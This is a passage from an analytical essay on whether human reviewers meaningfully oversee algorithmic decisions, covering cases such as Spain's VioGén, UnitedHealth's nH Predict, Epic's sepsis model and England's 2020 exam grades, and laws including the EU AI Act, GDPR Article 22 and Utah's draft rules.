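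Spain announced an overhaul in January 2025 that officials described as long planned, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The rules are in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), an order from the ministry's security department that took effect on 30 June 2025. The overhaul removed the lowest level, "no apreciado" (no risk detected), partly because some women who received it later suffered serious attacks. Officers must try to check the victim's account against other sources and to mark as few answers as possible "not known". They have up to 72 hours to settle the first assessment. The order states that the system doesn't learn or adjust its own cut-offs. It describes the officer as making the final decision, whether or not they agree with the system, but still lets officers change a result only upwards ("al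 alza").

The restriction is reasonable because leaving a woman unprotected before an attack is much worse than sending a patrol she didn't need, and a raise-only rule stops a dismissive officer from lowering the score. But it also means that every override creates work. Some officers are responsible for more than 100 victims each, and Eticas cites observations that police relied more on the automatic score as their workload grew during the pandemic. The designers set the boundaries between levels partly according to the resources available for protection, so an officer who thinks a woman belongs in a higher level has to find resources that the designers assumed the police did not have.

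VioGén has kept growing, and so has the dispute over it. It had 111,166 active and supervised cases in September 2026 (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados*). A month later the Madrid region demanded an urgent review because only 1% of active cases were rated high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*), though the share was already as low as 0.85% in 2021. In November Spain's transparency council gave the Interior Ministry ten days to hand over its records of technical incidents (Sánchez, 2026, *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*). The ministry is now preparing another protocol with new risk factors drawn from dozens of killings and attempted killings, but the next government will have to introduce it, according to Borraz (2026, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*).

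### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Spanish officers may defer to a score because they trust it or lack time. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, the American health insurer, alleges that managers pressed staff to conform to a tool's estimates. The allegations concern the weeks of nursing or rehabilitation that patients often need after leaving hospital, as covered by Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built the tool, nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing her with about six million others in a database.

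Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive and prominent critic of the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026) that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and that Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter adds that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the AI tool projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline regardless of what the patient's doctor said.

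A target of 1% leaves almost no room for judgment. If the tool projects 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. An employee who thinks a frail patient needs another week would exceed the projection by 35%, and she could do that only rarely without missing her target. If the allegation is true, the insurer kept humans in the loop but discouraged them from disagreeing with the tool, so adding another employee with the same target would have changed nothing.

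The reported "90% error rate" comes from the complaint and is based on appeals. According to the plaintiffs, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and about 90% of those won. That is about two appeals per 1,000 patients, with the other 998 cases unexamined. Patients who appealed probably had the strongest cases or the most determined families, so the tool's true error rate could be far below 90%. The low appeal rate is still troubling, because a right to human review that almost nobody uses corrects very few mistakes.

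The company disputes nearly all of this. In 2023 it said publicly that it uses the tool as a guide for families and care providers, not to decide coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the central allegations and any liability. It also notes that the court has dismissed most of the original claims and has not certified a class, so the plaintiffs can't yet sue on behalf of everyone affected. It admits that Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan from an affiliate and that the plan did not cover his care after the denial.

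No court has decided who is right. UnitedHealth asked the court to split the case in two, arguing that this could avoid costly evidence-gathering about the wider class. The court refused because it expected a split to cause more disputes, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce all or some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The documents include internal records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, and the court expects the case to be ready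 for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

Whichever side wins, the tool is unlikely to be the only cause of any harm. An estimate of how long similar patients stayed in care can be useful for planning, so if managers turned it into a quota, the fault lies in the quota. If employees made the coverage decisions freely, as the company's account implies, any wrongful denials were human errors. Someone who had examined Lokken and had authority to extend his care could have prevented the harm his family alleges, but that person would have needed protection from their own employer.

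### Epic's sepsis model

Hospital staff who used Epic's sepsis model did not know accurately how well it worked. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better with early antibiotics. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, offered a model that recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes and could alert staff when the score crossed a threshold. The model used a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method, fitted to about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had published a large test of it.

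Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic reported a figure between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documents, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

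At the threshold used in the study, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays. Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays, of which the model caught 843 and missed 1,709 (67%). About seven in eight alerts were false positives. Doctors had already spotted many of the true cases. The patient had not received antibiotics promptly in only 183 of the 843, so roughly one alert in 38 pointed to a patient whose treatment it might have speeded up. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Changing the threshold can reduce missed cases or false alarms while increasing the other, but it can't raise the model's area under the curve of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds.

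The study measured predictions and did not count injuries, so it does not show how many patients the model harmed. Clinicians go on examining patients whether or not an alert sounds, and a doctor who ignores a false alarm has done her job as reviewer. The danger is that she may feel reassured when there is no alert, or get so many false alarms that she ignores a real one. Experiments on how far clinicians defer to AI directly test whether they are falsely reassured. But even an excellent doctor at the bedside could not have discovered the model's overall accuracy, just as a judge cannot learn a tool's accuracy from a single risk score. One sepsis case without an alert can look like bad luck, and the problem became clear only when 1,709 such cases were counted.

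Hospitals could have done that counting before they switched the model on, by running it on their own past records. The fault lay mainly in buying the model on the vendor's figures without testing it locally. Michigan did have people watching the system as a whole. Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that its hospital deactivated the model in April 2020, after the pandemic changed the mix of patients and caused many spurious alerts. A committee responsible for clinical AI could act on the overall pattern, whereas individual doctors would have experienced the alerts as separate annoyances.

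Epic has since revised the model, so the 2021 results describe a superseded version. The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and was advising hospitals to train the new version on their own patients. Kamran and colleagues reported in *NEJM AI* in 2024 that the original model looked accurate when they counted scores from a patient's whole stay, but did little better than chance on scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the usual test for suspected sepsis. Much of its apparent accuracy came from signs in the record that clinicians already suspected sepsis, so a doctor who treated a rising score as a second opinion could have been seeing the effect of her own suspicion.

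### England's 2020 exam grades

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, England cancelled its summer exams, including the A-levels that decide most university places. Ofqual, the regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have achieved in each subject and to rank the pupils from strongest to weakest. Teachers' predictions tend to be generous, and ministers wanted grades to keep roughly the same value as in other years. So Ofqual used a formula to decide how many of each grade a school would get, and assigned them in the order of the teachers' ranking.

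For any grade, the core of the formula was:

share of pupils given the grade = C + r × (q − p)

Here C is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in the subject in recent years. q is the share that national patterns would predict for this year's pupils from their earlier exam results, p is the same prediction for the school's previous pupils, and r is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results were on file. Suppose 4% of a school's chemistry pupils used to get an A*, the top grade, and national patterns predict 10% for this year's pupils and 8% for previous pupils. If all of this year's pupils have earlier results on file (r = 1), the school gets 4 + (10 − 8) = 6%. In a class of 25 that is one and a half pupils, so the pupil ranked third can't get an A*, however good she is. Her own work counts only through her rank and her small effect on q.

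The formula was too unreliable for very small classes, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades where a school had five or fewer pupils in a subject, and partly used them for somewhat larger classes. Private schools have more small classes. When results came out on 13 August, the share of A and A* grades had risen by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives, the state schools that admit pupils of all abilities. Across England, 39.1% of A-level grades were lower than the teacher's estimate, and 3.5% were at least two grades lower.

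Teachers had ranked the pupils, but nobody reviewed each pupil's grade before it took effect. A school could appeal if the calculation had used the wrong data or if its past results were a poor guide to that year's group, but a pupil could not appeal on the ground that she deserved a higher rank. On 15 August Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams and withdrew them within hours. Two days later, after protests, the government and Ofqual let every pupil keep the higher of the calculated grade and the teacher's. By then universities had turned some applicants down, and several courses were full.

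An earlier review by hand would have caught the absurd cases, such as a strong pupil whom the formula failed because someone at her school had failed the year before. It could not have settled most of the others. No one had sat an exam, so a reviewer would have had to rely on the teacher's opinion, which Ofqual had chosen to discount. Raising one pupil's grade would also have meant lowering another's or letting grades rise nationally. Once the teachers' grades counted, the share of A and A* grades rose from 25.2% in 2019 to 38.1%.

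Once ministers cancelled the exams, fairness to each pupil conflicted with stable national results, and a person checking individual grades had no authority to choose between them. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, told MPs in September 2020 that the fundamental mistake had been to believe the public would accept the arrangement. Pupils that year had to look for a person to help them after the formula had set their grades. With the newer tools that schools now argue over, such as AI-writing detectors and dropout warnings, a teacher can talk to the pupil before acting on the output.

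## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

A law that calls for human review may require only that a person be present. It may also require that the reviewer understand the system, be competent to judge its output, have time to do so, and have the authority to change the result. Few laws require all of these, and it is easy to meet some without the others. For example, an insurer's doctor who signs off a denial within seconds is present, qualified and authorised, but has not reviewed the case.

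### Which systems the European rules cover

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed requirements. It applies them to *high-risk AI systems*, a legal category, and divides them between the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For example, a company that sells software for reading scans is a provider, and a hospital that uses it is a deployer.

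Some systems are high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, including many in justice and education. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside safety check under existing EU law. The law firm Osborne Clarke gives medical devices as an example, and most diagnostic software counts as a medical device.

The duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both dates. The table gives the new dates and examples, mostly from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

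| Setting | High-risk | Not high-risk | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts, prisons and probation | Estimating whether someone will reoffend; drafting a judge's reasoning | Transcribing a hearing; searching case law by keyword | 2 December 2027 |
| Schools, universities and exam boards | Proposing marks that count towards a final grade; assessing applicants for admission | Tutoring feedback that never affects a grade; averaging marks already given | 2 December 2027 |
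| Emergency care | Deciding which patients need help first | Scheduling staff | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | Reading a CT scan for signs of bleeding | Booking appointments | 2 August 2028 |

According to the Commission's draft, a provider cannot avoid these duties by promising that a person will make the final decision. The category depends on what the system is for, so a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a reviewer has full power to reject its output. One of the draft's examples is a tool that scores detained young suspects for their risk of reoffending. The tool is high-risk even though officials weigh the score alongside other information and make the decision themselves.

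The Act exempts systems with a minor role, such as sorting applications by school year or tidying up a finished text. A provider can use the amount of human involvement to help show that the role is minor. But a system that recommends an outcome in a particular case has too much influence to count as preparation. A system that profiles individuals can never use the exemption, which rules out a court's risk assessment tool because it profiles people by design.

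The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version. They also may not cover some of the justice tools described so far. The European Commission notes that automated software falls under the Act only if it meets the definition of an AI system, which requires it to infer how to generate its outputs. A fixed points table that a clerk could add up by hand may not qualify, although a judge can defer to it just as readily as to a neural network.

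Older systems may also be exempt. While the amendment was under negotiation, Soares (2026) reported in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that systems already on the market when the duties begin need not comply unless they are significantly modified. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, warned that such a system could stay exempt indefinitely. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, so it should matter less for courts and state schools than for private hospitals.

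### A person has to take part

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has made the legality of some decisions depend on whether a person was involved. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. People covered by the contract or consent exception can still request human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

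Because Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, institutions have a reason to add a person for appearance's sake. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, made an argument of this kind in 2020. It said its grading formula involved no automated decision-making because teachers and exam board officers had a part in the grades, according to an August 2020 statement by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Teachers had ranked the pupils but could not change the grades the formula produced.

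European data protection authorities had already tried to close this gap. Their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions require human oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and the agency gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, the applicant would have had no one to question, because the lender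 couldn't explain the score and the agency could deny having decided anything.

The court considered what determines the outcome rather than who makes the final decision. The ruling has limited reach in criminal justice because a parallel 2016 directive, not the GDPR, governs police and criminal courts when they deal with crime. The directive prohibits solely automated decisions that harm someone's legal position unless a law authorises them with safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. A European country that copied Louisiana's parole rule would have to give an excluded prisoner that right.

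The UK has kept the idea of Article 22 but reversed its default. Since 5 February 2026, organisations may generally automate significant decisions, but Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires them to tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use health data remain much more restricted. Human intervention under Article 22C comes after the decision, and only if the person affected asks for it, so the safeguard depends on people knowing that they can ask. The UnitedHealth lawsuit suggests that very few may do so.

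A neighbouring provision, Article 22A, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. That wording excludes rubber-stamping, but Parliament didn't define "meaningful" beyond telling organisations to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed the question in a report of September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) recounts the committee's conclusion that a person's mere presence is not enough. The committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output.

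An examiner who starts from an AI's proposed mark of 14 could still fail the committee's test even if she is free to change the mark, because seeing the 14 has already influenced her. The committee also recommended an AI bill and prior approval for high-risk systems. These are proposals to the government and are not yet binding.

The AI Act does not generally require a human in the loop. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. How much oversight is required depends on the risks, the setting and how independently the system acts. An exam board whose staff monitor marks as the software releases them could therefore comply without anyone approving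 each mark.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. No one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

American rules on when a human must take part in a decision are narrower and vary by state. Illinois lets judges use a validated risk assessment tool at the bail stage but forbids them to deny release on that basis alone. California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, bars health insurers from letting an algorithm deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history. The law also bars insurers'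 tools from relying solely on data about groups of patients, which critics say nH Predict does. The law would not have applied to Gene Lokken, whose Medicare plan came under federal rules.

### The reviewer has to understand the output

Three of the five abilities listed in Article 14 concern understanding. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the reviewer to understand what it can and can't do and notice when it behaves abnormally, to stay aware of automation bias, and to interpret the output correctly. All three apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

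For the sepsis model in the last section, the duty to explain the system's limits would have mattered most. A doctor needs to know how many alerts are false and how many sepsis cases the model misses. If the provider gives the hospital only its own favourable figures, the doctor may understand what the screen shows and still misjudge how far to trust the model.

The automation bias duty is easier to satisfy formally. A provider could put a warning on the screen and argue that reviewers are now aware of the bias. The experiment on the *Loomis* warnings gives reason to doubt that such a warning would have much effect. Article 14 doesn't require the provider to show that awareness improves anyone's decisions.

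In the United States, whether clinical decision support software is regulated as a medical device can depend on whether clinicians can understand its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain software that informs or advises a health professional, provided that it does not analyse images or certain signals and that she can review the basis for its recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this test in guidance that it revised in January 2026. It advises developers to describe in plain language the software's logic, the data behind it, how they validated it, and what patient information is missing.

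So software can fall outside the FDA's device rules because a competent reader can check it, whereas under the AI Act a human reviewer doesn't change a system's category. The American approach makes sense for a tool that cites a guideline and applies it to a patient's kidney function, because a doctor can check that and regulators can reasonably leave the check to her. But the software can qualify even if she never opens the explanation, because the exemption depends on what the software lets her do. The head-scan tool would not qualify even if a doctor could check it, because it analyses an image.

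According to Azra Bihorac's article *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a US federal rule will end the requirement that certified health record systems disclose how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs. After the change on 28 December 2026, a hospital will have to ask the vendor for that information, so clinicians may have less to read about the tools they use.

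Some states have given defendants access to the workings of pretrial tools. Idaho requires developers to open the records they used to build and validate a tool to public inspection, and prevents them from claiming trade secrecy. In Illinois, defence lawyers are entitled to see the scoring system and may challenge the tool's validity. These rules inform the judge indirectly, by letting the defence, which has a reason to look for faults, examine the tool. They would have addressed much of Eric Loomis's complaint about COMPAS.

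### The deployer has to choose someone competent

Article 14 mostly binds the provider, but the deployer chooses the reviewer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. For example, a hospital must choose the radiologist, and an exam board must choose the examiner.

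The Act doesn't specify what the reviewer should be competent at. A radiologist may be excellent at reading scans but know nothing about how a model fails on images from an unfamiliar scanner, and a data scientist may understand the model but not the scans. SB 1120 is more specific about clinical knowledge. It requires the person who denies care to be competent to evaluate the particular clinical issues in the request. That would stop an insurer from sending a cancer case to a doctor with no grounding in cancer treatment, but it doesn't require the doctor to know anything about the software.

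Most of Article 26 deals with what the institution must do around the reviewer:

- It must follow the provider's instructions and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and representative.
- It must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that normal use poses a risk as the Act defines it, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.
- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them.
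- It must tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them, with separate rules for law enforcement.
- Public authorities must register their use, and may not use a system that is missing from the EU's database.

These duties cover failures that no reviewer could catch from a single case. Michigan's hospital chose to switch off its sepsis model, and Article 26 would require that kind of response wherever the alerts endangered patients. The logs could also show how often reviewers change an output, if the system records those changes. Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough for some purposes, though. A school might discover a pattern in its grades only after comparing two summers, and by then it could lawfully have deleted the first summer's logs.

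California's SB 503 places similar duties on institutions. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September. Developers and deployers of health care AI must identify, document and reduce specified risks of biased results, and deployers must keep monitoring for them. The COMPAS dispute showed why the organisation, rather than the individual reviewer, should do this work.

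### She has to have time

Laws give the least detail about how much time a reviewer must have, though too little time can make every other requirement ineffective. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at the American insurer Cigna that matched claims against lists of approved treatments and passed mismatches to company doctors for denial. Over two months the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine, low-cost services and did not deny care, because patients had already received it.

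A licensed doctor signed every one of those denials. California's SB 1120 would make such quick reviews hard to defend for the decisions it covers, since nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. But the law sets no minimum review time, and an insurer could argue that a minute is enough.

Article 14 does not mention time. A regulator could infer a requirement for enough time from the duty that systems be open to effective oversight, or from the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires from deployers. Neither reading sets a limit on how many scans a hospital can assign to one radiologist in a shift. A radiologist with 400 scans in eight hours has 72 seconds for each, without breaks. Whether that is lawful may depend on how difficult the scans are and what else she has to do with them.

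The FDA considers time when it decides whether software is a medical device. In an emergency, a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so software for time-critical decisions generally can't use the exemption. The agency's 2022 guidance gave an alarm for sepsis or stroke as an example. Losing the exemption puts the software under regulation but doesn't give the clinician more time. Crick argues that an engineer would add a condition to the parliamentary committee's test, requiring that the reviewer have permission and practical power to act within the time available.

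### She has to be able to change the result

The other two abilities in Article 14 concern the reviewer's authority over the system. She must be able to decide not to use it in a given situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She must also be able to intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, which reproduces one of the Act's explanatory notes, adds that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in limits it cannot override and should respond to its human operator.

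For a judge, the power to disregard a score matters far more than a stop button. A risk assessment tool does nothing between defendants, so there is nothing to stop. A stop button makes more sense for software that continuously releases marks or sorts a queue of scans.

The wording could be awkward to apply to VioGén, Spain's domestic violence tool, because police can raise a woman's risk level but cannot lower it. The AI Act lists tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, so if VioGén counts as an AI system, officers should be able to reverse its output "as appropriate and proportionate" under Article 14. Spain could reasonably argue that a one-way override is proportionate, but Article 14 would then permit a reviewer who can correct only one kind of error.

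In New Jersey, a judge may depart from the recommendation on release but must explain why in the order. The written explanation helps appeal courts and discourages arbitrary decisions. However, it also makes agreeing with the recommendation the quicker choice in a busy court. Requiring a one-sentence explanation either way would remove this imbalance but add paperwork.

California's AB 1979, also signed in September 2026, requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve the independent judgment of their licensed clinicians when software informs care. It also bars AI from independently performing work that the law reserves for licensed staff. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 903, which would have let software score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional's judgment to interpret the result. He objected that the bill's restrictions were too broad, including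 the requirement for direct approval of routine screening results, and invited further work. He also vetoed AB 2575, which dealt with protection for clinicians who override software.

There is a case for the SB 903 veto, because a nurse who must approve thousands of negative screening results may pay less attention to the few that need it. But together, the outcomes of these bills leave California clinicians with the right to their own judgment and no new protection if they go against their employer's software.

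### Utah's attempt to define meaningful review

Most of these rules leave regulators and courts to define "meaningful". Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tries to define it for medicine in a draft published on 24 November 2026. The office wrote the draft with Representative Dave Shallenberger for the 2027 legislative session and describes it as "not set in stone". The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes by what happens before a clinician decides.

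| Class | What the system does | Where it could operate |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, and takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides | Anywhere, under the draft's general duties |
| Directive | Carries out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, following an approved written protocol | Only under a state sandbox agreement |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | Only under a state sandbox agreement |

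The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state uses these agreements to adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. One of Utah's pilots for renewing prescriptions already runs under such an agreement.

In Nonalgorithmic's account of the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed clinician judges each output against the particular patient it concerns, and does so before the patient receives it. She must have the authority to change or reject it. Five practices do not count:

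- checking only a sample of outputs
- reviewing an output once the patient has already received it
- making sure only that the software worked or that someone filled in the paperwork
- letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- review by a clinician whose workload, time or information doesn't allow her to judge each output properly

The last of these makes workload part of the definition, which Article 14 does not do. A hospital could no longer call a system assistive if a doctor clicks "approve" 400 times a day and cannot judge each case at that pace. The rule against letting outputs go ahead by default is also useful, because a clinician's silence would not count as review, even if she could have intervened.

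The draft's definition of review excludes samples and later checks, but that doesn't show they are worse at catching errors. A careful audit of one output in twenty might reveal more about a model than a hurried look at all twenty. Under the draft, a hospital that prefers the audit would need a sandbox agreement. That requirement seems reasonable for a new prescribing system but burdensome for software with a long record of safe use.

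The draft would also require hospitals to record in writing who may act on each tool's output and when a clinician must review or overrule it. Hospitals could not make using a tool a condition of employment. Separate clauses deal with malpractice. None of these provisions clearly covers the kind of target alleged at UnitedHealth. A clinician under that pressure might have enough time and information, and the formal authority, to reject the output, but still feel unable to do so. The definition also doesn't require her to form a view before she sees the AI's answer, so a reviewer whose judgment is anchored to that answer could meet Utah's standard but not the one proposed by the British committee.

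### What the texts leave undefined

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who the reviewer is. The AI Act does give national authorities powers to investigate and to fine, so McClune goes too far in also complaining that nobody specifies how to enforce the Act's duty. But those authorities will need to decide what to look for. Technical standards were supposed to help, and a provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. The Commission has also promised separate guidelines on the duties.

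The European Commission's current draft comes closest to defining review in a passage about an exemption for software that looks for oddities in decisions people have already made, such as a teacher suddenly marking one group of pupils harshly. A person must properly review what the software finds before anyone changes a grade. The Commission says this review should be "meaningful and comprehensive" and cover everything that informed the original assessment. It also expects the software to give details of the discrepancy, not just flag it. The draft doesn't extend this standard to the person reviewing a high-risk system, though it would be odd to expect less of her.

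Courts will also have to work out the SCHUFA test case by case. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score plainly draws strongly on it. It is harder to tell whether a judge who follows a recommendation nine times in ten draws strongly on it, because she might have reached the same decisions alone. UK ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, which could settle some of these cases or create exceptions for favoured uses.

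None of these laws specifies what share of wrong outputs a reviewer must catch, or limits how many correct ones she may wrongly change. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that compliance tests will range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a hospital has trained its radiologists, given them an override button and warned them about automation bias, but it can't show whether they will notice a bleed that the software has missed.

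## Do judges' and parole boards' overrides of risk scores improve decisions?

It is hard to measure how many wrong outputs a bail judge catches, because nobody sees how the people she detained would have behaved. Researchers have still estimated how well judges do, and their results seem to conflict. In one large American city, most judges made bail decisions worse when they overrode the tool. In a Wisconsin county, following the tool every time would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. Both places used simple points tables, as did most of the courts studied here. The New York simulation and the Pennsylvania parole forecasts described below used machine learning.

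### From nine facts to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) makes its three forecasts from nine facts about a defendant. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, lists four factors that feed the score for missing court, seven for a new arrest and five for a new violent arrest. These are the points for a new arrest:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
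| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 |

Suppose a man of 30 is arrested for burglary. He has a charge pending from last year (3 points), a misdemeanour conviction (1) for which he spent a month in jail (2), and a court date he missed a few months ago (1). The PSA converts his 7 points to 5 on its scale from 1 to 6. He also scores 4 for risk of missing court and gets no flag for violence. No court has yet upheld the pending charge, and without it his 5 would be a 3. Courts may not change the factors or the points, and APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2025) forbids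 staff to calculate official scores by hand, to avoid errors.

Dane County, Wisconsin, used a local rule called the Decision Making Framework to turn scores into a recommendation. The rule combined the scores with local policy, state law and the county's resources, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), an interim report on a trial there. It could recommend cash bail, against APPR's advice. Because each county writes its own rule, a score of 5 might lead to cash bail in one county and regular check-ins in another.

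A judge may override a recommendation because she thinks the forecast is wrong, or because she accepts the forecast but disagrees with the county's policy on how to respond to it. Researchers usually count both as overrides, but only the first tests how well she predicts.

Some tools leave judges and parole boards more errors to correct than others. Researchers usually summarise a tool's accuracy by its AUC, or area under the curve. Here, this is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who was rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who wasn't, with ties counting as half. Pretrial tools usually have AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, compared with 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model.

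Those figures are modest. Suppose 250 of 1,000 defendants would be rearrested if released, and a tool with an AUC of 0.70 flags the 200 with the highest risk scores. If the scores of those who would be rearrested and those who would not follow bell curves of equal width, about 93 of the 200 would be rearrested, nearly twice as many as in a random selection. The tool would still be wrong about more than half of the people it flags, so a judge could correct many errors if she could identify them.

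### Grading a decision when half the outcomes are missing

Outcomes are known only for the people someone chose to release, which is called the selective labels problem. If a judge detains 20 of 100 defendants and 12 of the 80 she releases miss court, the court's records would look the same whether she detained the 20 least reliable people or 20 who would all have turned up. The problem also distorts tests of the risk tool. If judges detain people because of warning signs that the tool never records, the high-scoring people they release will be safer than the high-scoring people they detain, so testing the tool only on released people uses an unrepresentative sample.

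One way around the problem is to choose at random which cases come with a score. The judge still decides every case. With enough cases, the groups with and without scores will contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released. If the judge releases two more of these people per hundred defendants when she has the score, she must be demanding bail from two fewer, even though no one can identify them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) use this method in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* to measure how a score changes both kinds of error, though the method can't give the total number of errors.

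The other way needs no experiment. It uses lenient judges' records to estimate how people whom a strict judge would have detained behave when released. Arnold and colleagues used it to measure discrimination in New York City's bail decisions. It works only if cases reach judges more or less at random and there are enough very lenient judges to learn from.

### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County ran a randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges in criminal cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first such trial in a real-world setting. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the court a printout of the defendant's scores, the recommendation and the record behind them only if the number was even.

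At first hearings in Dane County, court commissioners then chose between a signature bond, which frees a defendant on his promise to return, and cash bail, which he must deposit before leaving jail. The commissioners always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job and family, and prosecutors sometimes added more about the arrest or his record.

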